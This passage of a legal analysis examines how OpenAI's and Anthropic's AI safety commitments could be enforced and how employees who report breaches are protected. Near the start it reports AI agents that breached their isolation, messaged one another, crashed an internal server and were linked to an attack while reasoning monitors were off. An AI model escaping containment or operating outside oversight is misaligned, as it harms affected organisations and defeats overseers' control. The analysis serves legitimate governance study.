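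Showing who breached a condition is harder, because employees seem to have made the key decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages since 12 May, and on 4 July they crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and the attack followed that month. The software that monitors models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. Resuming them was clearly a decision about safety and security, but the mission-only clause binds the PBC's board and the members of the SSC, not the engineers who run tests.

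An attorney general would therefore do best to start with the committee's approval right. If the contract between the Foundation and the PBC required approval for tests like these and nobody asked for it, the PBC broke the contract. The nonprofit would then have to explain how the right it had promised the state could be "effective". A court would apply ordinary contract law, interpreting the words and checking what happened without deferring to OpenAI's view of the risk.

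OpenAI would probably reply that the contract covers releases and general policies, and that a committee of part-time directors cannot approve every change to a test server. That is a reasonable defence if the contract is worded that way. The contract is not public, though Bonta should have a copy.

The committee's members would face a different standard. If they knew about the escapes and let the tests continue, a court would usually defer to them, provided they had made an informed decision in good faith. If nobody told them, the attorney general could rely on a duty that Delaware courts have recognised since the *Caremark* case in 1996. Under that duty, directors act in bad faith if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings.

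In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder of an ice-cream maker to sue its directors after a fatal listeria outbreak because, on the facts alleged, the board seemed to have no system for monitoring food safety. OpenAI's directors are in a better position because they have a safety committee. But if two months of escapes never reached the committee, an attorney general could argue that the system existed only on paper. Applying *Caremark* to the Foundation's directors is an inference, because the leading cases concern for-profit companies.

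In paragraph 12, OpenAI promised to "continue" its measures to mitigate risks, so the attorney general could also look for a breach by comparing OpenAI's safeguards before the attack with those of October 2025. The *Report Card* notes that, shortly before the attack, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, the fourth safety team to go in roughly two years.

*Not For Private Gain* points to the Frontier Governance Framework, a narrower safety policy that OpenAI published in May 2026. It mostly covers models in use outside the company, while the older Preparedness Framework also covers models that OpenAI uses internally. The Preparedness Framework remains in effect, but OpenAI, which promised to review it at least once a year, has not updated it since April 2025.

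Neither fact proves that OpenAI dropped a safeguard, because other staff may have taken over the team's work. OpenAI can also cite its response to the attack, which its spokesman said included the reports, stronger safeguards and notifying the affected organisations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Since paragraph 12 promises measures and not results, a court would probably want proof that OpenAI had abandoned a safeguard, not just that one had failed.

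The public evidence therefore does not show a breach, but the decision to resume testing on 7 July is the one most worth investigating. If the SSC's approval was required and OpenAI did not seek it, the breach would be easy to prove. If the PBC's directors took part and discussed a launch date, they would also have broken the mission-only clause.

### A release over the committee's objection

The PBC would breach its contract with the Foundation if it released a model after the SSC had ordered it not to. The attorney general could prove the breach with the committee's decision and the launch announcement. The directors' sincere belief that the model was safe would be no defence, because the approval right leaves the release decision to the committee.

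The Foundation promised the state that the committee would continue to have the power to halt releases. If the Foundation went to court at once or replaced the PBC's directors, it could say that it had kept its promise and the PBC had defied it. If it did nothing, the attorney general could argue that the committee had no real power because the company could ignore it, and that the Foundation's directors had failed in their own duty to the mission.

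OpenAI would probably dispute whether the committee had given an order. The two formal interventions that Kolter described were requests for a delay. If the PBC went ahead after such a request, it could say that the committee had never used its power to *require* anything. The members could prevent this argument by recording an objection as a binding decision.

OpenAI could also argue that giving a few selected customers early access was not a "release", a word the MOU does not define. But the approval right in paragraph 9 covers "PBC actions relating to safety and security", which is wider than the power to halt releases in paragraph 11, so it would probably apply to limited access too.

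Open defiance is unlikely, though, because the directors could get the same result less openly by changing the SSC's members. The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, and a Delaware board can generally make such changes. Nine of the eleven people who would vote on the change also sit on the PBC's board. The Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but not of a change in its membership. The board could replace two members who had voted against a release, and the new majority could approve it the next day.

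No condition clearly forbids the Foundation's directors from replacing committee members days before a valuable launch. The attorney general would have to sue the directors for disloyalty to the mission, and they would say that the members they removed had misjudged the risk. Courts normally defer to such decisions, but the timing would be strong evidence of bad faith. This is an inference from the MOU and general Delaware law, and the Foundation's unpublished rules for the committee might offer more protection.

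A release the committee had approved would be even harder to challenge. Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI had classified Astra as having critical cyber capabilities without first updating the Preparedness Framework, which sets no safeguards for models at that level. Paragraph 11 allowed the committee to stop Astra but did not require it to. An attorney general would have to show that the committee's members had considered something other than the mission. The members could answer that OpenAI had added new protections, including isolated test environments and extra monitoring.

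California's frontier AI law may be the more practical tool for such a release, because it penalises a developer that fails to follow its own published framework. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. If the claim is right, the state would not need to prove what the directors were thinking.

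### Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more capable. The version in force until February 2026 included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge in a rewrite that took effect on 24 February. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

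Anthropic has no agreement with an attorney general, so any breach would have to be of the balancing duty in section 365(a), applied to the purpose in its certificate. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes the certificate as saying that the benefit the corporation "will promote" is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Google DeepMind describes its mission in almost the same words on its website, but that statement doesn't give its directors a duty to balance. Anthropic's wording has legal force, though how much is an open question.

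A critic could argue that "responsibly" must mean something, and that Anthropic's former policy is the best evidence of that meaning. The company had promised to stop if it could not make its models safe enough. Under the new policy, whether it stops depends partly on how close its rivals are, which has no bearing on whether its models are safe. On this argument, the board now requires the company only to be no more reckless than its competitors, rather than to act responsibly.

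Anthropic could reply that its board was free to adopt the policy and is free to revise it. Nothing public suggests that the certificate incorporates the policy, and section 365(a) does not require directors to strike the same balance every year. Anthropic could also defend the change by arguing that if the most careful developer stops while others continue, less careful companies will lead the field and the public may be worse off. Directors may lawfully give weight to that argument because it concerns the public and not only the shareholders.

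A court would then apply the safe harbour for informed and disinterested decisions. A claim that no sensible person would have approved the change would be very unlikely to succeed, because many serious people accept the argument about rivals. A shareholder would have a better chance with minutes showing that the board had discussed only revenue and the coming stock-market listing. If management had changed the policy without a board decision, the safe harbour might not apply, but the shareholder would then have to prove a failure of oversight.

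The rewrite therefore almost certainly does not breach Anthropic's PBC duty. No court has considered a safety policy under section 365, so this conclusion is an inference from the statute and *Drakes Landing*. It also assumes that the board followed an ordinary decision-making process, because its records are not public.

OpenAI's directors would have less freedom to make the same change. Under the mission-only clause, they could still argue that pausing would help less careful rivals, but a memo warning of lost sales would be evidence of a breach. Under Anthropic's new policy, a competitor's strength is a reason to carry on, but OpenAI's directors would have to explain how such a change fitted the OpenAI Charter, under which OpenAI has reason to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first.

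A state could still sue Anthropic under consumer law for making a false statement if it kept telling customers that it would pause after it had decided to drop that pledge. Shareholders may also learn more about the change from the statement that section 366 requires every two years. If the board had used the old pledge as a standard for measuring the public benefit, it would have to report how well the company met that standard or adopt a new one, and shareholders could see the change.

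## Whether the duties last

The MOU has no expiry date, and under paragraph 27 it ends only if the attorney general and the nonprofit both agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot end it on its own. But much of what it protects could disappear while the agreement stayed in force. Some of its promises last only as long as the nonprofit holds certain shares, and others describe a certificate of incorporation that shareholders can amend.

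### Giving up the Class N shares

Under paragraph 2 of the agreement with the California Department of Justice, the nonprofit controls the PBC for as long as it holds the Class N shares. The nonprofit's own board decides when, "if ever", to give them up. Under paragraph 7, the nonprofit's vetoes also last for as long as it holds those shares. They cover a sale of the company, a change to the article that states the mission, and any new shares with a vote on directors.

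If the board surrendered the shares, the PBC could change its mission without asking the nonprofit. The attorney general might not get advance notice either, because Paragraph 19 requires notice before the nonprofit consents to a change, and that consent would no longer be needed.

It is less clear whether the attorney general would get notice of the surrender itself. Paragraph 19 does not list a surrender, but he could argue that it is "a change of control of the PBC", which is listed. OpenAI could answer that the paragraph deals with the Class N shares separately and, for those shares, requires notice only of amendments to the certificate. The attorney general has the better argument, because the Foundation owns only about a quarter of the PBC and controls it only through these shares.

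The commitments on the SSC contain no such condition, so the committee would keep its contractual right to approve safety decisions. But the Foundation could no longer replace PBC directors who ignored the committee, and would have to sue them or the company instead. The mission-only clause would also stay in the certificate until shareholders voted to remove it.

Charity law protects the shares better than the notice clause does. The power to choose the directors of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a valuable charitable asset, and the Foundation's board could not lawfully give it away. Nine of its eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so a court would examine their motives closely. There is a precedent in Pennsylvania. In 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey put the company up for sale. The state's attorney general persuaded a court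 to block a sale, and the trustees abandoned the plan.

A sale of the Class N shares at a high price would be harder to attack, because the Foundation's directors could argue that the money would do more for humanity than a power they rarely used. Both attorneys general objected to a similar exchange of control for money in the December 2024 plan. They could object again on the same grounds, but OpenAI could now cite paragraph 2, in which California accepted in writing that the board might one day give up the shares.

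OpenAI's managers have their own reason to want the Foundation to keep its special powers. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI, while Elon Musk was bidding for the nonprofit, was considering giving the nonprofit special powers to fend off a hostile takeover. The Foundation is therefore most likely to give up its powers if its board becomes independent enough to annoy management, or if a large group of investors makes this a condition of investing.

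### How a PBC changes or drops its purpose

Until 2020, a Delaware PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock to abandon its public benefit. The reform that rewrote the 2% rule for balancing suits also removed this requirement, and a PBC now follows the ordinary procedure in section 242 of the corporation statute. The board adopts a resolution recommending the amendment, and holders of a majority of the outstanding voting shares approve it. A company can use the same procedure to reword its purpose, for example by deleting "responsibly", or to stop being a PBC.

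The board still has a duty to balance when it recommends the change, so a shareholder with a large enough stake could sue over the recommendation. But the safe harbour would protect informed directors who have no conflict of interest, and after the vote there would be no public benefit left to enforce. Founders who want a more durable mission can write a higher voting threshold into the certificate. Under Section 242, shareholders can remove that threshold only by the same higher vote.

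At OpenAI, the Foundation's veto over Article III of the certificate is a stronger protection than any threshold, but it might not cover a merger, which can also replace a certificate. Delaware's courts have held that a veto over amendments does not necessarily extend to mergers. In the MOU's quotations, the veto that protects the Class N shares' rights applies to changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", while the veto over Article III does not include those words. The PBC's board would have to approve such a merger first, and the Foundation could replace the directors who proposed it, so the gap matters only if the Foundation does not act.

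At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share gives them a bare majority of the votes. Under Delaware's default rule, that is enough to approve or block an amendment without any other stockholder's support, though the board must propose it first. If the certificate adds nothing to the default rule, the founders could drop the mission with the support of the directors they elect and the seventh director, whom they and the Trust have to agree on.

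Founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, presumably through the Class E shares, which employees hold and which vote only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz says these shares are almost entirely proportional to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. When Anthropic described the Trust in 2023 on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, shareholders in general held the power to overrule it. A large enough supermajority could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required share grew as the Trust gained power.

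OpenAI's Class N shares confer control, but Anthropic's Class N shares have no vote except where the law requires one, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock-market listing. Anthropic's shares of this class are mainly for strategic business partners, and Mowshowitz names Google and Amazon as holders. The biggest corporate investors therefore could not vote Anthropic's mission away, although their shares generally gain a vote if sold to an unaffiliated buyer.

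Assuming that neither certificate sets a higher threshold, these votes would remove the mission:

| Company and circumstances | Vote needed once the board proposes the change |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, while the Foundation holds the Class N shares | A majority, plus the Foundation's written approval |
| OpenAI, after a surrender of the shares | A majority; about two-thirds of the other shares would suffice if the Foundation voted against |
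| Anthropic, while the founders hold the Class F share | The founders' vote |
| Anthropic, after the Class F share ends | A majority of the ordinary voting shares |

### How xAI gave up its status

Elon Musk's xAI was formed in Nevada in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but had ended that status by 9 May 2024, according to state records that CNBC reported on in August 2025. In May 2024 Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission, in an earlier case that he later withdrew.

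xAI did not announce the change. OpenAI's own lawyers were still calling it a PBC in their letter to Bonta a year later. The company was privately held, so there were no public shareholders to inform, and no attorney general had a right to notice. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, an ordinary company.

xAI was a Nevada company, so the episode is not a test of Delaware's voting rule. It shows how easily a developer can drop the status when its founder controls the votes and nobody outside has to approve. OpenAI would need the Foundation's approval and would have to notify California first. Anthropic has no outside body to notify, but as a listed company it would have to put the proposal to its shareholders in a public document.

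### The stock-market listings

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offering raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The listing also allows stockholders to bring a balancing suit with $2 million of stock, a lower threshold than before.

Anthropic's public shareholders share 49.9% of the votes on general matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but they cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), slightly overstated this when it argued that they would have "zero voice" in how the company is run. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from the exchange's rule that most directors be independent. OpenAI could not use that exemption if it listed,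 because the MOU separately requires an independent majority on the PBC's board.

Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" on the cover of the filing and gives it a separate heading among the risks to investors. It also warns, as the Los Angeles Times commentary noted, that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". This warning does not remove the directors' duty to balance. It mainly protects the company against investors who might later claim that it had promised success, but it would also help the company if a critic treated the stated purpose as a guarantee.

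On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that "we will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. Amodei's promise is not in the certificate, so the board could abandon it as it abandoned the pledge to pause. Investors and state officials could still quote it if they accused the company of misleading the public.

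OpenAI is further from a listing. It submitted a draft filing confidentially in June 2026 and had not decided on timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). That month, Axios expected that OpenAI's filing would probably be public by the time Anthropic set its share price, but by early October OpenAI had neither filed publicly nor set a date. Sam Altman has suggested that a listing is unlikely before 2027, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. OpenAI has therefore not yet had to explain in a public filing what the Class N shares mean for investors. US rules require it to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

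The EyesOnOpenAI coalition has asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to insist on a full explanation. CFi.CN's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of the dispute, lists as risks that the Foundation could sell its ordinary shares and still control the company, that it must put its charitable mission ahead of the share price, and that a court might order OpenAI to transfer more shares to the charity. The article wrongly calls OpenAI the first listed company that a charity would control; a charity has controlled Hershey for decades.

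Before a listing, banks and large investors might ask the Foundation to surrender its Class N shares to raise the offering price. If OpenAI listed with the shares in place, new investors would have bought knowing about the Foundation's power, and would have little reason to complain when it used that power. A later surrender would also become public, because a listed company must report a change of control to the SEC within four business days. That report would come after the surrender, so an attorney general who wanted to stop it would still need the advance notice.

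### Federal moves against state AI laws

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the task force would need to show that a law conflicted with the Constitution or a federal statute. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

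If Congress passed a law displacing state rules on AI, OpenAI might argue that the law also displaced the conditions. The most useful precedent for the attorneys general is *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), in which passengers sued the airline for changing the terms of its frequent-flyer scheme. Congress had barred states from enforcing laws on airline prices and services, but the Supreme Court let the contract claim go ahead because the airline had chosen its own terms. OpenAI's nonprofit also agreed to the conditions in a signed document.

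OpenAI could point to *American Trucking Associations v. City of Los Angeles* (2013). The city's port had required trucking companies to sign contracts with rules on parking and signs. The Supreme Court rejected the city's argument that these were ordinary business terms, holding that the port was acting as a regulator because it had backed the contracts with criminal penalties. An attorney general who extracts safety commitments in return for not objecting to a restructuring also uses a regulator's power. But the attorney general did not threaten anyone with prosecution, and OpenAI could have refused and defended its plan in court.

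A court might treat the conditions differently depending on their subject. States have always governed corporate and charity law, which covers who appoints the PBC's directors, when the nonprofit gives notice and how it uses its assets. The SSC's power to halt a release and the promise to mitigate risks look more like AI regulation, so they would be more exposed to preemption. Much would depend on how Congress defined the state laws it was displacing and whether it spared laws that apply to every business or charity.

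The mission-only clause would probably survive whatever happened to the MOU, because it is in the PBC's certificate. A federal law aimed at state AI rules would not normally change a company's internal rules. Shareholders might still be able to enforce the clause after the attorneys general had lost their powers over safety.

### New attorneys general

Both attorneys general's offices were on the ballot in November 2026, for terms beginning in January 2027. Bonta was seeking another term, but the MOU does not depend on him, because he made it "on behalf of the People of the State of California" and a senior assistant attorney general signed it. Paragraph 20 leaves the hiring of experts to "his/her sole discretion", wording that allows for a successor.

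A successor could still stop enforcing the agreement without ending it. Paragraph 18 requires OpenAI's people to be "available" to meet the office, so no meetings would take place unless the attorney general asked for them. The successor could also ignore a missing annual report. OpenAI would remain bound. The office reserved all its rights in paragraph 28, and California allows four years to sue on a written contract, so a later attorney general could act on recent breaches. OpenAI would then argue that the office's long failure to object showed how both sides understood the terms.

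A successor could also agree to end the MOU. Paragraph 27 requires both parties' consent but no hearing, public announcement or judge's approval. If the MOU had been part of a court judgment, the parties would have had to ask a judge to release OpenAI, and critics could have tried to be heard. The clause protects the MOU better if OpenAI changes its mind than if the attorney general's office does. California also has an economic interest in keeping the company. According to a recital in the MOU, OpenAI brings the state more than a billion dollars a year in benefits, and the company could use the possibility of moving its headquarters to ask for easier terms.

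Delaware's conditions would not end with California's, since Jennings obtained them separately. They are less secure in one respect, because they are part of her office's own decision rather than a contract signed by both sides. A successor could probably relax them just by saying so. No successor in either state could release the Foundation's directors from their duty to the mission, which comes from Delaware law and the nonprofit's certificate. Later attorneys general could enforce that duty even if both sets of conditions had ended, but they would first need to learn what the directors had done.

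## Whether an employee who reports a breach is protected

California and Delaware protect whistleblowers from retaliation only when they report certain kinds of wrongdoing, and breaking a promise to an attorney general is not one of them in either state. An AI company's employee who reports such a breach is probably protected only if the same facts also point to a violation of a statute or regulation, as they often will in California.

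### What an employee has to show in California

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information to someone the section lists, if the employee had good grounds to think the information showed a breach of the law.

The list of protected recipients includes any government or law enforcement agency, any person with authority over the employee, and any colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Giving information to a public body conducting an investigation also counts. Journalists, outside researchers and safety nonprofits are not on the list. The wording does not limit "government agency" to California agencies, so a report to Delaware's attorney general should count as well as one to California's. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's*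 (2023), California's Supreme Court held that a report can be protected even if the recipient already knew about the violation.

The employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a violation, even if that belief turns out to be wrong. In *Ross v. County of Riverside* (2019), a California appeals court held that the employee does not have to state expressly that a law has been broken. This helps engineers, who can usually describe what a system did but not which statute it violated. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports a disagreement over SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. An employee who had made the watchdog's accusation to Attorney General Bonta would have needed reasonable grounds for it, but would not have had to prove it.

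The reported violation must be of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. This condition is the hardest for reports about safety missions to meet, because companies mostly write those missions into contracts, certificates of incorporation and their own policies.

Section 1102.5 also protects an employee who the company suspects has gone, or is about to go, to the authorities. It covers reports made in a previous job, so an engineer who reported OpenAI to the state and then moved to Anthropic would also be protected from retaliation by Anthropic.

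Refusing to take part is riskier than reporting. The section protects an employee who refuses to join in an activity that "would result in" a violation, without mentioning reasonable belief. An engineer who refuses to launch a model may therefore have to show that the launch would actually have broken the law, which a colleague who launches it and then reports it does not have to show.

### How a court decides why the company acted

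Companies rarely admit to firing someone for whistleblowing, so much depends on who has to prove the reason. A unanimous California Supreme Court settled that question in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), in an opinion by Justice Kruger.

Wallen Lawson worked for PPG, a paint manufacturer. He said his supervisor had ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to colours nobody had asked for, so that the retailer would have to sell it at a deep discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson complained twice to the company's ethics hotline and told the supervisor he would not tint the paint that way. PPG, which had already put him on a performance plan for missing his targets, fired him some months later. A federal judge ruled for PPG because Lawson could not show that the company was using his poor performance as a pretext for firing him.

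The Supreme Court held that the judge had used the wrong test. Under the right one, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, which it can be even if the company also had a genuine complaint about the employee. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. Kruger traced the rule to 2003, when legislators wanted to encourage whistleblowing after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The court did not decide whether PPG had fired Lawson unlawfully.

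The test suits employees of AI developers well, because their employers will nearly always have another reason to give for firing them. Almost everyone at such a company handles secret information, and many are careless with it at some point. A company that fired a whistleblower for copying a file would have to show that it would also have fired someone who copied the same file and reported nothing.

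The law firm LCW explains that since January 2024, California has presumed retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, unless the employer rebuts the presumption. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 497* (2023) places this presumption in a separate provision, section 98.6. That section covers some of the whistleblowing that section 1102.5 protects, so an employee who wants the presumption should sue under both.

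An employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees, plus a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. The penalty would be negligible for OpenAI or Anthropic, but the damages could be large if an engineer had lost unvested shares. Another provision lets an employee ask a court for a temporary order before trial, which could include reinstatement. Getting the job back may matter more than money to someone who wants to keep watching how the company tests its models.

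### Delaware's narrower law

Delaware's Whistleblowers' Protection Act defines "employee" more broadly and wrongdoing much more narrowly. According to the Delaware Code's *Whistleblowers' Protection*, it covers independent contractors as well as ordinary staff. An employee can report to a public body, a supervisor or the employer, and needs only a reasonable belief that a violation has occurred or is about to occur.

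The Act covers two main kinds of violation. The first is a serious deviation from standards that protect people from health, safety or environmental hazards. These standards must exist under a law, rule or regulation of Delaware, one of its local governments or the United States, so a breach of California's frontier AI law would not count. The second is a serious deviation from financial management or accounting standards meant to prevent fraud or the misuse of funds. An employer's own rules count as financial standards but not as safety standards, so the Act can protect a Delaware accountant who reports a breach of the company's accounting rules but not an engineer who reports a breach of its safety policy.

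The violation must also be an act of the employer or its agent. Section 1102.5 has no such limit, which matters at OpenAI because most staff work for the PBC but may learn of a violation by the Foundation.

The employee also has a heavier burden of proof and must show that the protected act was the "primary basis" for the dismissal. A company with both a lawful and an unlawful reason would therefore win if the lawful one weighed more. An employee who complained to the company only orally must also prove by clear and convincing evidence that the conversation took place. The remedies are good, however. A court can order reinstatement, back pay and damages, and the employee has three years to sue.

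An engineer in San Francisco would rely on California law. Employment law normally follows the place of work, and the internal affairs doctrine does not extend to the dismissal of employees. Section 925 of California's Labor Code also stops employers from using a contract to deprive employees who mainly live and work in California of the state's protection, unless the employee's own lawyer negotiated the term.

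Delaware's Act lets an employee sue in the county where the violation occurred, where the employee lives, or where the employer "resides or has their principal place of business". OpenAI might count as residing in Delaware because it is incorporated there. But a court would still have to accept that Delaware's legislature meant the Act to cover a dismissal in San Francisco, and it probably would not.

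### Which breaches count

Section 1102.5 probably does not protect an employee who reports only a breach of the MOU. The MOU is an agreement between the state and the nonprofit, and breaking an agreement is different from violating a statute. An employee could argue that the MOU's terms are a kind of state rule because the attorney general made the agreement under a statute. But a rule or regulation normally applies to everyone in a category and goes through a public process, whereas the MOU binds one organisation that chose to sign it.

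The notice terms are a possible exception. Paragraph 20 of the MOU with the California Department of Justice requires OpenAI to give notice under section 328 of Title 11 of the California Code of Regulations. An employee who reported that the nonprofit had agreed to a change of control without telling Bonta could argue that she was reporting non-compliance with a state regulation. OpenAI would answer that the regulation applies only because the parties wrote it into their agreement. Even if OpenAI were right, her belief that she was reporting non-compliance would probably have been reasonable.

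An employee who reports that the Foundation has broken its charitable duties has a stronger claim to protection, because the Supervision Act is a state statute. Section 17510.8 of the state's Business and Professions Code also requires a charity to use donations for the purposes for which it sought them, which would apply to OpenAI's early donations. An employee who reported that the Foundation had diverted donated money to private use would be reporting a violation of a statute under any interpretation.

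Protection is harder to establish if the complaint is that the Foundation's directors were passive, for instance that they never asked about the agents' escapes. The directors' duty of care comes mainly from Delaware case law, while section 1102.5 of the Labor Code mentions only statutes, rules and regulations. OpenAI could also point to section 1102.7, which sets up a whistleblower hotline at the attorney general's office for reports of statutory violations and, separately, "violations of fiduciary responsibility" by companies. A court could infer from the difference between the two sections that the legislature chose not to protect reports of fiduciary breaches. The best reply is that both attorneys general have treated the Foundation's safety duties as part of what they supervise, so an engineer who relied on their position would have had reasonable cause to believe that a breach was unlawful.

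It is an open question whether section 1102.5 protects a report about a PBC's directors, because their duty to balance comes from another state's statute. The section refers to a "state or federal statute" without saying which state. When Delaware's legislature wanted to limit its own Act, it wrote "the laws of this State", and California's could have done the same. The history that Kruger described also helps the employee, because Enron and WorldCom harmed shareholders across the country. The counterargument is that California passed the law to enforce its own public policy and has little interest in how a Delaware company's board weighs profit against its stated benefit. The employee has the stronger argument on the text, but relying on it without a court ruling would be unwise.

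Even if employees are protected when they report a breach of Delaware's public benefit corporation statute, few could use that protection. An engineer who thinks a release was reckless seldom knows what the board discussed, and so has little reason to believe that it failed to balance the interests the statute lists. A company secretary who took the minutes or a lawyer who advised the board would be more likely to know, although the duty of confidentiality would make it harder for the lawyer to report.

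OpenAI's mission-only clause adds another step to the argument because the clause is in the certificate of incorporation, not in a statute. The employee would have to argue that directors who ignore a restriction in the certificate also violate section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which the MOU cites for the clause. That argument is plausible, but no court has considered it as a basis for whistleblower protection.

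Section 1102.5 covers reports of violations of local, state or federal rules, so a breach of a private company's internal safety policy does not count by itself. A workplace notice published by CSUDH, a state university, also lists unsafe working conditions as something an employee can report. That category concerns dangers to staff, so it would not cover a model that could attack a hospital's network.

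Many internal policies have a public counterpart, though, and under SB 53 a departure from a developer's published framework can violate state law.

Employees are usually best protected when they report misleading safety statements, because the UCL is a state statute. The California Department of Justice's own lawsuit over OpenAI's statements gives an employee with evidence that a company's safety statement was false very strong grounds for believing it unlawful. The UCL can also help protect an employee who reports a breach of the MOU. If OpenAI tells the public that the SSC can halt a release and then ignores the committee, that is evidence that the public statement was misleading.

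In the table, "settled" means that the statute's wording answers the question, although the employee would still need evidence. The Delaware column assumes that the Act applies to the employee.

| What the employee reports | Section 1102.5 | How certain | Delaware's Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of the MOU alone | Probably no protection; the notice terms may be an exception | Reasonable inference | Very unlikely |
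| Foundation diverts donated money | Protection | Settled | Possible for a Foundation employee, as misuse of funds |
| Foundation's directors neglect the mission | Probably protection, if the employee links it to the Supervision Act | Reasonable inference | Very unlikely |
| PBC directors fail to balance | Wording favours protection | Unknown | Very unlikely |
| PBC directors break the mission-only clause | Depends on treating a breach of the certificate as a breach of statute | Unknown | Very unlikely |
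| Departure from an internal safety policy alone | No protection | Reasonable inference, close to settled | No protection, unless the rule is financial |
| Departure from a framework that SB 53 requires | Protection | Settled | No protection |
| Misleading safety statements (UCL) | Protection | Settled | Very unlikely |

An employee does not have to choose one row, because the same event often fits several. If the report sets out the facts fully, a lawyer can find the statute later.

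### Where to report, and what to hand over

The MOU gives employees no hotline or other reporting channel, no right to speak privately with Attorney General Bonta and no promise that OpenAI won't retaliate against whistleblowers. OpenAI can send people who agree with its management to its regular meetings with Bonta's office. An engineer who wants to give Bonta a different account has to approach him like any other member of the public.

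When Bonta announced his subpoena, the California Attorney General's office asked anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents and risks to use its online reporting page. Employees can also call the office's whistleblower hotline, and the office must keep a caller's identity confidential during its initial review. Both kinds of report go to a law enforcement agency, which satisfies section 1102.5.

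A report to the SSC might not be protected. The committee's members are directors of the Foundation, while the engineer works for the PBC. The members can require safety measures, which arguably gives them authority over the work, but they do not supervise individual engineers and are not the engineer's fellow employees. A court might well accept that the committee has enough authority for the report to be protected. An engineer who wants to avoid that uncertainty can copy the report to a manager or the PBC's compliance officer, who clearly have enough authority.

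Among the employees whose names Alabama demanded in its August subpoena, those who had reported a legal violation to a manager are protected even if they never contacted a state. Employees who had said only that a test was unwise probably are not, and OpenAI's list of names would not show who belongs to which group.

Section 1102.5 forbids any rule or policy, including a confidentiality agreement, that prevents employees from giving the authorities information about a suspected violation. But the section does not apply to policies that protect trade secrets, or to action against employees who violate them. At an AI company, that exception could cover a lot of information, including model designs and training methods. Under federal law, a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law, is immune from liability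 under trade-secret law. That immunity does not clearly prevent the company from firing the employee.

The safest way to report a breach is therefore to describe what happened without taking any secret documents. For example, an engineer can tell Bonta's office that a monitor was off on a certain date and name the record that will confirm it, and the office can subpoena that record.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 illustrates the risks of sharing information outside the company. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with that person.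 OpenAI fired all three a week later. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

The researchers dispute this. Balesni wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property and called the firing "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

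Section 1102.5 would not protect the researchers if OpenAI fired them only for talking to the outside researcher, who was neither an official nor a colleague. The researchers say they also raised concerns inside the company about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control. The section can protect internal reports of illegal conduct, but a design that is hard to monitor is not in itself illegal.

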